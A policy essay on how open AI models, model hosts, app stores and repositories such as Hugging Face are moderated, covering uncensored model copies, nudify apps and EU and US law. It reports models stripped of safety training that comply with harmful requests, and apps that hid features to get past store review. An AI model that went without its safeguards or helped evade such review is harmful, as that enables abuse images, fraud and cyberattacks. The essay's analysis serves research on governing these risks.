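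In the pilot, participating servers notified IFTAS of new posts. IFTAS fetched any attached files, computed their codes and compared them with several databases. When a file matched or nearly matched an entry, a person reviewed it. IFTAS reported confirmed cases to NCMEC, the American centre that receives such reports, and notified the server concerned.

IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* reports that eight services with about 450,000 accounts, 30,000 of them active each month, sent in 1.86 million files over 26 weeks. IFTAS filed 53 reports covering 80 files, or about 4.3 files per 100,000. There were a handful of false positives, mostly from commercial databases. The true number of illegal files was probably higher, because IFTAS didn't report matches that were too difficult for the reviewers to classify.

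IFTAS thinks the whole network, with 1.6 billion posts, must contain tens of thousands of such files. The number would be about 33,000 if the other servers resembled these eight, but they may well be worse, since administrators who don't care about the problem wouldn't have joined the pilot. Administrators also can't rely on complaints to find these files, because people who trade them in private messages don't report each other.

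The service worked, but IFTAS couldn't raise enough money to keep it running. In *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* (2025), the IFTAS director put the cost of the core technology at more than $60,000 a year, before legal advice and human review. The organisation's planned budget, including the service, was $1.2 million, but it raised just under $10,000 in 2024, mostly from small donors. Foundations told the director that the work was vital but didn't fit their current goals. In March 2025 IFTAS (2025) announced that it was ending the service. It also stopped developing FediCheck, a tool that applied its blocklists automatically, and released the code for others to use.

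The $60,000 comes to $2 a year for each of the pilot's 30,000 active users. Collecting the money was the bigger problem. Volunteers run most servers and charge nothing, and an administrator gains from a safer network whether or not they contribute. This is consistent with Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, in which free riding was worst when one contribution could serve everybody.

The Carnegie Endowment suggests that commercial servers such as Threads could publish the reasons for their blocks in a form other servers can import, and offer smaller servers their moderation tools. Meta, which owns Threads, supported the work behind this proposal. The 800 servers that promised to block Threads might not want to depend on Meta. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attack, already offers its customers free scanning for known abuse images. A shared service seems most likely to last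 if a company runs it alongside a profitable business, though small servers would then depend on that company's goodwill.

Commercial model hosts have an advantage here because they have paying customers and could each contribute to a shared safety test or filter. Hobbyists who host a model for friends are in much the same position as volunteers on Mastodon.

### Would defederation work on model hosts?

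Defederation hurts a blocked server because its users lose people to talk to. Colglazier and colleagues think this is why those users posted less, although the study didn't test the explanation. A private exchange with a model doesn't need an audience, so the 21% fall in posting doesn't show how much misuse would fall if other hosts cut off a permissive one, and the best guess is that it wouldn't fall at all.

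Some misuse needs an audience. A person who uses a permissive host to write 500 abusive messages still has to post them somewhere, and a social media server can block the account or server they come from. The block would work equally well if the person had used a strict host or written the messages without AI. Blocking doesn't help when the user needs only the model's answer.

Hash matching is similarly limited because it finds copies of known files, while a model usually produces new text or a new image each time. A host could use hash matching to check pictures that users upload, but it would need a filter that can judge new content to check the model's own answers.

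The study of administrators may be more useful to people who make software for hosting models. If two thirds of Pleroma's administrators never went beyond the default settings, many hobbyist hosts probably won't either. A reasonable filter that is switched on by default in the software could reach more of them than a blocklist would, though a permissive host could switch it off.

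## What can app stores and model repositories enforce by refusing to list something?

Hobbyists who never change their software's default settings still have to get a model from somewhere, usually a repository such as Hugging Face. If the repository refuses to list a model, this affects everyone who would have downloaded it there, whether or not they care about safety. Apple and Google have controlled phone apps this way since 2008, and their record gives some idea of what a repository could achieve.

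### How a store controls what people install

An app store checks each submitted app against its rules before publishing it. If users, journalists or officials complain later, the store can remove the app or tell the developer to fix it. If a developer keeps breaking the rules, the store can close the developer's account, which takes down everything else the developer sells there. That threat matters more to a company with ten popular apps than to someone with one dubious app, who can try again under another name.

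An app store's refusal matters less when people can install the app another way. An iPhone normally runs only apps that Apple has approved. Android phones have long let their owners install apps from outside the official store, after some warnings. Both kinds of phone can also open websites, which neither store can remove.

App stores' power to refuse apps has led to competition complaints, because stores can use it to protect their income as well as their users. Apple and Google take up to 30% of what people pay inside apps. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued both companies in 2020 after they removed the game for taking payments directly. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act has since 2024 required Apple to let iPhone owners install apps from rival stores. Apple still runs a basic check on these apps, mainly for security, but the rival store decides what content to allow.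 A developer that Apple refuses can therefore still reach some European iPhone owners, as it could already reach Android users. These other routes probably weaken listing rules most for apps that people go looking for.

Rival stores don't explain the failures described below, though, because all of them happened in the official stores.

### Apps that make fake nude images

Google Play and Apple's App Store both have rules against apps that take a photo of a clothed woman and make her appear naked or nearly so. Google's rules mention apps that claim to undress people, "even if labeled as prank or entertainment apps". In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested such apps using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. According to its report, *Broken Promises*, the group found 55 of these apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. Of these, 38 were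 in both stores, so there were 64 different apps.

The Tech Transparency Project and the broadcaster CNBC then contacted the two companies. Apple said it had removed 28 apps, although the group counted 27, and Google removed 31. Each store removed a little over half of the apps on its list.

The Tech Transparency Project repeated the exercise twice. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, it tested the top results of a few searches and found that both stores were running advertisements for such apps, and that their search boxes sometimes suggested terms that led to more of them. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), published in October, it set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. All four accounts could download dozens of the apps.

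| Month in 2026 | What the testers looked at | Apps found | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Search results, plus a list from CNBC | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 27 or 28 Apple, 31 Google |
| April | Top 10 results for 7 search terms | 18 of 46 Apple, 20 of 49 Google | 15 Apple, 7 Google |
| October | First 15 results for 14 search terms | 135 across both stores | Google suspended some, number not given |

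The problem didn't necessarily grow between April and October. The October test used twice as many search terms, including ordinary ones for photo and video editing, and went further down the results. By then both stores had blocked several of the most obvious searches. The group also counts apps that go no further than putting a woman in a bikini, so its totals cover more than fake nudes. Outsiders can't count the apps that reviewers rejected, so these figures don't measure how many the stores kept out.

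Apple and Google may be lax because checking every feature of every app is expensive and nobody makes them do it. The Tech Transparency Project suggests another possible reason, which is that the stores earn money from the apps. The 135 apps in the October test had brought in $3.9 billion worldwide, so the stores' share, at 30%, could be as much as $1.2 billion. But many customers of those apps may have wanted an ordinary video effect, and the apps in the April test had made only $122 million in total. That seems a weak reason for such large companies to risk a scandal.

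Outside pressure did change some apps that stayed listed. By spring, three apps that had produced nudes in the January test no longer did, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. A developer in Tokyo, whose app used xAI's Grok to make images, said he hadn't known it would produce anything so extreme, and he tightened the settings. These developers were like the owners of open mail relays who hadn't known they were causing trouble, or hadn't cared until it threatened their own business. A store can sometimes get a developer to improve a filter without removing the app.

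Most of the known removals followed a complaint from someone with influence. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple removed several soon afterwards, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online may not know which app made it, and would find it much harder than a city attorney to get Apple's attention.

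### Apps that changed after approval

Some developers got past review by hiding what their apps did. 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, describes an investigation by the non-profit AI Forensics into apps that looked like tools for trying hairstyles or making pet portraits. One such app showed a harmless version to people who found it in the store, but those who came through certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could see different features, which the app loaded from a website.

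AI Forensics linked 444 app records to a network of nudify apps, though not all were in the stores at once. On 11 September, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps after *WIRED* told it which web domains were involved. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had changed the website later. Google had removed most of the apps on its own store before the magazine asked.

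On 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment, Apple tightened its rules against hidden features and explicitly banned apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. A clearer rule helps Apple justify a removal, but reviewers still can't inspect a web page that the developer writes after the review. Anyone who put a model host on an approved list after testing it once would have the same problem, because the host can rewrite its instructions the next day.

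Advertising may have been a better place to intervene. The developers meant the hidden features for people who arrived through an advertisement, so they needed advertisements to find customers. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising, but its figures don't show how many people the apps still reached.

Removal also doesn't disable copies already installed. When Apple or Google took down an app during the October test, it kept working on phones that already had it, so a schoolboy who had installed it could keep using it. Removal did stop new customers from finding the app in the store, which may be most of what matters for a business that relies on advertising.

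### Why models are harder to judge than apps

Model repositories are newer than app stores, and their operators have had less practice. In November 2023, Gorwa and Veale wrote in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that governing these repositories was one of the hardest problems online platforms had faced. Repositories let hundreds of thousands of people use models they couldn't have built themselves, and some of those uses are harmful or illegal. Gorwa and Veale argue that the problem is hard because an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

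Image models trained to depict one person call for different rules than general image models. If someone has trained a model on photos of one actress so that it can draw her in any pose, a moderator can ask whether she agreed to it. People can use a general image model for harmless pictures or for blackmail, and banning it because of the blackmail would also take it away from everyone else.

Moderators can't tell what a model does by looking at its file. They have to run it, which costs money for a large model, or rely on the uploader's description. Hash matching works well for known images of child abuse, but it would find only exact copies of a known model file. Compressing a model changes its hash, even though the compressed version behaves much like the original.

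### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face has 18 million users, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026). Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, break into them or write malicious code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The policy lets Hugging Face remove content or disable access to it, and requires people who complain to confirm that their claims are true (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*).

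The important word is "designed". In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safety training. Such a model will help with an attack if asked, but also with anything else, so its maker can plausibly say it wasn't designed for attacks.

In early October Hugging Face took down a model that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered a similar model without those words in its name, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Uploaders can easily satisfy a rule based on marketing by renaming the file without changing the weights. Hugging Face didn't apply even that rule consistently. In November it still hosted a model from another uploader, whose description of it advertised it for offensive security work and said it had written working ransomware.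 The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the other.

Its record on sexual images is similar. Hugging Face also has "Spaces", where people can use a model on the website without downloading it. AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image tools there, and seven would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). AI Forensics also found that almost three quarters of requests in the largest Spaces were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to sexualise a person (MLex, 2026). It concluded that Hugging Face forbids this material but lacks the tools to prevent it.

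Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over any other part of its site. When it provides a model through its own website, it acts as a host as well as a repository, and it could add a filter or switch the service off for everyone at once. Copies outside the company's control therefore don't explain the weak enforcement on Spaces.

Hugging Face's rules may change under a new owner. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia agreed on 2 September 2026 to buy the company for about $11.9 billion, plus $1 billion in shares to keep its staff, and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to the whole industry. Nvidia is large enough to afford more moderators and has more to lose from bad publicity. But it also sells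 the chips that people use to run open models, so it benefits when more people download them.

### What happens when a repository removes one model

The 10a Labs study discussed earlier is the most detailed on how these models spread. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Other users had then made 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original.

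Copying a model in this way has an innocent purpose, to make it fit on ordinary computers, but it also means that a removal seldom gets rid of the model. Suppose a repository's moderators have a 90% chance of finding and removing any given listing, independently of the others. With an original and two copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With an original and nine copies, it is 65%. Nine copies is a plausible number, since one prolific producer's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each.

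Moderators could enforce removals better by following the links between listings. Many uploaders state which model they started from because this helps others find their work, so a repository that removed an original could remove the labelled copies too. Uploaders would probably label their models less honestly once they knew the labels were used for removals. Copies on other sites and on people's own disks would remain.

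New models also keep arriving. Producers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after someone released software that made the process much easier. In May, the public radio station WYSU (2026) carried an NPR report that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts define the models differently, so they can't be added or compared directly. An AI model also classified the listings for 10a Labs, again without a human check, so the exact totals deserve some caution.

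### Where listing rules might still work

Copying is much more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. But three accounts made 52% of all copies, and the largest alone made 36%, using partly automated software and a public page where people could request a model. 10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply.

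If Hugging Face persuaded those three accounts to skip models without safety training, it would affect half the copies. The spam trade similarly relied on a few banks, but those were slow to replace. Anyone with a decent computer can compress a model, so new copiers might soon replace the old ones. Closing the accounts outright would not help either, because people would lose other models they use. One of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were copies of this sort.

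One of the three accounts, responsible for 11% of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. This is close to a test of how much a single removal achieves, but the researchers don't report the figures needed to judge it. They say that the account's models survive elsewhere as further copies, but not how many there are or whether fewer people downloaded them.

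Easy installation may matter more than the number of copies. Most of the exposed machines in the scans were running Ollama, which has its own list of models that users can install with one short command. Of the software projects that 10a Labs found using models without safety training, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of models was used in 30% of the projects, and the researchers attribute its popularity mainly to its place on Ollama's list.

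The timing supports this explanation. The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models and at about the time Ollama's list was maturing. Developers seem to have used what was convenient and ignored most of the rest. But other things also changed in 2025, including the general quality of open models, so the timing is only suggestive.

If Ollama dropped that family from its list, a developer could still find the file elsewhere and load it by hand. Some would instead use a listed model that still had its safety training. As with the banned forums, the people who gave up would mostly be the less committed ones, while a criminal who planned to make money from the model would take the extra ten minutes to find and load it.

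### The case for listing these models anyway

Removing a model's refusals can be useful for legitimate work. A security team may want to see what an attacker could do with a model, which is hard to test if the model keeps refusing. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" but accepts that they help professionals investigate weaknesses (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). A programmer who makes software for removing refusals told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research.

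Nobody has good evidence for or against that last claim. The projects in the study by 10a Labs give a rough idea of what people build. General chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Someone who processes court records or medical files might choose such a model simply because other models refuse to process descriptions of violence. But a fraudster processing stolen documents would also be using a document-processing program, which is why 10a Labs classed most of the projects as ambiguous.

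Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher who has studied how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets users adapt a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

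The risk depends on what the original model can do. Stokel-Walker reports that in a September 2026 test by Anthropic, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. A weak model that never refuses is mostly a nuisance, so a repository could reasonably apply its strictest rules to altered versions of the most capable models and leave the rest alone.

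A repository can also restrict a model without removing it. It could keep the model out of search results, or require people to give their names and state a purpose before downloading it. Security teams would probably put up with that. One of them could still pass the file on, but a teenager couldn't come across it by accident.

These arguments don't apply to models that exist to make sexual images of a particular person without her consent. These models have no comparable research use, and a moderator can often recognise them from their names and sample pictures.

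### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025. It did so under pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The publication had earlier shown that people were using Civitai to create pornography of others without their consent.

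The payment companies got Civitai to change its rules. But when the site hinted in May that changes were coming, its users began organising on the chat service Discord to save the models. Civitai then announced the ban and gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models. More than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face, whose own policy forbade such content. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still there more than a week after 404 Media had reported them, including at least one aimed at sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness.

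Advance warning from app stores led several developers to fix their apps, but on Civitai it gave users time to copy everything. A repository that expects such copying could disable downloads before hearing appeals, though this would penalize uploaders who had done nothing wrong.

The pressure also fell on only one site. Card companies had more success against pirated software because one manufacturer pursued every seller. To get the same result with these models, someone would have to monitor every repository and be able to put pressure on each one. Visa would have little leverage over a site that distributes files for free and takes no card payments.

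Payment companies are also poorly suited to setting content rules. They answer to their shareholders and banks, and they may prefer a broad ban to separating abuse from lawful work. Civitai's users had no more say in the new rules than email senders had in the rules of early blocklists. In this case the rule was good, and Civitai could have adopted it without pressure from payment companies.

### Phones and files

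App stores have performed unevenly even with much stronger tools than a repository has:

| | App on an iPhone | Model file |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone block installation? | Apple usually can, though less so in the EU | No, once a copy exists elsewhere |
| What can a reviewer check? | How one version behaves | A description, or the model's answers if someone runs it |
| What happens after removal? | Existing copies may work, but the developer loses new customers | Existing copies work, and anyone can share them |
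| What does the uploader lose? | An account and access to paying customers | An account that is easy to replace |

Many of the apps also depend on a model running on somebody's server, so a regulator or cloud company can sometimes shut down the service behind an app. A model running on a home computer doesn't depend on such a service.

Controlling models as tightly as Apple controls iPhone apps would take a chip or operating system that blocked any model not on an approved list. The check would have to recognise compressed and altered copies, which hash matching can't do, and it would give one company a veto over what people run on their own machines. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it will control both a leading repository and many of the chips that run the models, so it would be better placed than most to try this. Huang's promise to keep the site open suggests that it won't.

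## Who is answerable in law and contract for what a host changes?

Once a host has a model's weights, nobody can physically stop it from changing them, but a court or regulator might hold someone responsible for the result. That could be the developer, whoever modified the model, the host that serves it, or the user who asked for something harmful. Developers rely mostly on contracts, which are weak. European law is more detailed, but its main test for modified models doesn't cover most of the changes hosts make.

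### What developers' licences forbid

A licence is the developer's permission to copy, change and share a model. A model card is the page on which the uploader describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the licences and model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

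| What they looked for | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence | 61.4% |
| A usage policy | 21.2% |

Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use a model for nearly anything as long as they keep certain notices.

The 21.2% leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, because Alibaba publishes their usage policy on its website but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences. Qwen made up another 19.2% of the sample, so about 40% of the models had a policy somewhere. The figure for safety information is probably too high, because the study searched for keywords, including "capabilities" and "availability", that could appear in any advertisement for a model.

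Popular models weren't better documented than less popular ones. The amount of safety information in a model card depended mainly on the developer, and Meta and Google tended to include more than Alibaba did.

### Why a usage policy may not bind a host

Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a policy against fraud on its website. A host then runs the model for scammers, and the developer wants to sue.

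The developer may have little basis for arguing that the host broke a licence such as Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use the model. Its conditions cover how people pass on copies, not what they do with them. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't accept any that exclude particular fields of use, so the other approved licences have the same gap. These licences are also mainly copyright permissions, and nobody knows yet whether copyright protects weights, since it normally requires a human author. If copyright doesn't protect them, the host may not need the developer's permission.

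The developer could argue instead that the host broke a contract, but a contract requires agreement. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, if the visitor had no clear notice of them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller linked to at the bottom of its web pages. A host that downloaded a compressed copy of a model from a stranger may never have seen the developer's policy.

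A developer has a better case if it writes the restrictions into the licence and makes people accept them before downloading. Meta, for example, made Llama 4's usage policy part of the model's licence and can end the licence of anyone who breaks it, but it would first have to find out about the breach.

Common open-source licences protect the developer by disclaiming warranties and limiting liability, so a host whose customers are harmed by a bad answer will probably struggle to recover its losses from the developer. Hosts have a firmer contract with their own users, who usually accept terms when they open an account. A hobbyist host who doesn't require accounts has no such contract.

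### A safety card and a stricter licence

Chae and colleagues propose two documents to replace this patchwork. One, a safety card, would name the models that a new model was built from or learned from, and describe how its developer trained it to refuse requests and how it behaved in tests of realistic misuse. The card would apply only to that exact release. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace the card, ideally after retesting the model.

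One proposed revision of Apache 2.0 would attach a usage policy borrowed from Meta's policy for Llama 4. The developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously broke the policy, and that person would have to stop using the model and anything derived from it. Anyone who passed on a modified model would have to disclose the change in its model card.

A host could avoid much of this. The disclosure rule applies to people who distribute copies of the model, and a host that keeps the weights on its own servers and sends out only answers arguably isn't distributing copies. Rewriting the standing instructions or switching off a filter also doesn't create a new model, so the card would stay the same even though the served system had changed. The usage policy would still apply, but a permissive host could choose a model without one.

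Chae and colleagues accept that developers will rarely be able to enforce licences in court. They hope repositories will help by making people acknowledge the safety information before they download a model, displaying well-documented models more prominently, and removing models that people repeatedly misuse. That may be optimistic, given how unevenly Hugging Face has applied its existing rules.

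### Four roles under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies whether or not anyone has agreed to a contract. A company's duties depend on its role, and one company can have several roles.

| Role | Example | Main duties that could concern open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A developer that releases weights | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with more duties for the most powerful models |
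| Modifier that counts as a provider | A company that retrains a model on a huge scale | The same kind of duties, but only for what it changed |
| Provider of a system | A host that offers a chatbot under its own name | Telling users that they are talking to an AI and marking AI-generated content |
| Deployer | A school that uses the chatbot in its work | Labelling deepfakes, and extra duties for high-risk uses |

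A firm that only sells software developers access to someone else's unmodified weights is hard to classify under EU rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, which the model's developer has usually already done. The firm may not be offering a finished system either, in which case its customers would bear the duties for systems. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the model's developer keeps its duties for the model when others build it into their products, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market.

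The heaviest duties for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a system its provider advertises for general use counts as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses. These duties can also pass to an organization that uses someone else's system. A school that used a general chatbot to grade exams could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do the required testing and paperwork.

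None of this will apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The same amendments require the original provider of a system to give a new provider like the school documentation and technical help. The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many hosts will probably do so. The high-risk list is also about decisions that affect people's lives, such as who gets a job, and doesn't generally cover whether a chatbot will help someone write scam emails.

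### How small a fine-tune can be

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the result is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as PYMNTS quotes them. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

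A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and C is the number of basic arithmetic operations. A model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose a host fine-tunes this model on 10,000 legal documents of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 15 million tokens and about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one millionth of the original training compute. To reach the threshold, the host would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, more than 300,000 times as many.

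The fine-tune could still change what the model refuses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which training on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safety training. It also cites a 2023 finding that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so even a fine-tune far bigger than this one would usually stay well under a third. A host can also remove a filter or rewrite the standing instructions without any training.

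If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, it can use a fixed threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives these thresholds as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The legal fine-tune used about 46,000 times less computation than the lower threshold.

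The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In principle, the Commission could decide that a small change had greatly increased a powerful model's risk. But it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its FAQ describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider. Even a modifier above the threshold would mainly have to document its changes and its new training data.

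The Commission chose a high threshold to spare the many small companies that adapt models. That seems reasonable for paperwork about training data, but the threshold is a poor way to identify hosts that have made a model less safe.

### The open-source exemption and enforcement

Developers of open models can avoid some duties. They don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

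To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and information about how to use it. The developer must also let people use, change and share the model freely, and must not make money from it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer would lose the exemption by charging for commercial use or by collecting users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the data were used only for security.

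The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, even if they give the weights away. The exemption also doesn't free a host from the transparency rules for chatbots.

Duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could fine breaches only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. National authorities also gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the European Commission. Until then, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had mainly held technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose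 AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expected to continue these discussions and to use its formal powers when cooperation failed.

### The new ban on sexual images

Another rule in the 2026 amendments fits hosts much better. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio.

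A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if three things are true of a system with another purpose:

- Its design or features make such images a foreseeable result that people can reproduce.
- Getting them doesn't require significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent the images and to deal with misuse that it notices or that people report.

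This test depends on what the served system does, however little training the host has done. The European Union's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse, so most layers of local policy count as safeguards. A host would have trouble defending itself if it offered a general image model without any filter and the service undressed people in images on a plain request. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. For small companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a host with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of up to €140,000.

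The developer of an open model could be responsible too, if it offers a system that makes these images easily. But regulators must take account of how the developer released the system, including whether it was open source. If a host had to do serious technical work to defeat the developer's safeguards, responsibility would presumably move to the host. The outcome is less clear if the host only switched off a filter that came with the weights. A court could decide that this wasn't a "significant technical modification" and that the developer should have expected it.

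Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act doesn't treat private individuals as deployers when they use AI for personal reasons, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would have to answer under other laws.

AFP's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) reports that EU governments and lawmakers agreed in June on tougher rules under which people who design AI systems that create child abuse images could go to jail. The rules were not yet in force.

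### Should the law reach modifiers directly?

The new ban covers one kind of harm. Williams and colleagues consider what governments could do about modified models more generally. They focus on Britain and the EU, and they set out three approaches that governments could combine:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main problem for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on modifiers | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Thousands of modifiers, many with little money or expertise |
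| Make developers guard against later changes | Few companies to supervise, and most have resources | A developer can't monitor copies or revoke access to them |
| Clarify liability law or publish voluntary guidance | Little new regulation | Victims must prove who caused the harm, and modifiers can ignore guidance |

Duties on modifiers could include registering with a regulator, testing the changed model, adding safeguards and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues worry that the cost would drive some small firms out of the market and that others would ignore the rules because they didn't expect to get caught. A modifier may also know too little about how the original model was trained to judge the effects of its changes.

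If governments regulated only developers, a company could get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Developers might also respond by forbidding useful changes.

An advantage of liability law is that nobody has to predict every risk in advance. A company that adapts a model for a particular field can foresee some dangers better than the original developer could, so it should be easier to show that the company was careless. But the victim of a scam email usually doesn't know which host's model wrote it, and a host without logs couldn't confirm that its model did.

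Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, then adding duties for developers, and regulating modifiers only if serious harm continues. They sketch a test for deciding which modifiers to cover:

1. Is the original model powerful enough that the law already regulates its developer?
2. If so, did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, did the modifier have another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk?

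A modifier would be covered if the answer was yes to the first question and to at least one of the other two. It would then have to register and show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the danger.

This would catch some changes that the Commission's threshold misses. The security consultancy described at the start fine-tuned a model to answer questions about breaking into networks. If the original model were powerful enough, the consultancy would probably have to register, because it knew that its version would help with more attacks. It could then point to its staff accounts and logs as evidence that it controlled the risk. The hobbyist who compressed a model to fit on a gaming PC would probably not be covered, even if compression had weakened the safety training, because they had no reason to know that it had.

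A drawback of the test is that a modifier who never checks for danger has less reason to believe there is any. Regulators could reduce this problem by listing warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the developer, that a modifier couldn't claim to have missed. The proposal also leaves out anyone who runs a model unchanged, including a host that serves a badly trained model to the public.

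In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm. They suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that the modified model caused the harm, and news reports rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model.

### American law and the proposals before Congress

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The federal law that comes closest to covering hosts is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI-made images. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry their users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

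Under this law, a user who posts a fake nude can go to prison, and the social network has to take the image down. A host that made the image and sent it privately to that user probably isn't covered, because it neither published the image nor runs a forum. Laws against fraud, hacking or child abuse material could apply to a host that knowingly took part in a crime, but it is hard to prove what a host knew if it keeps no records.

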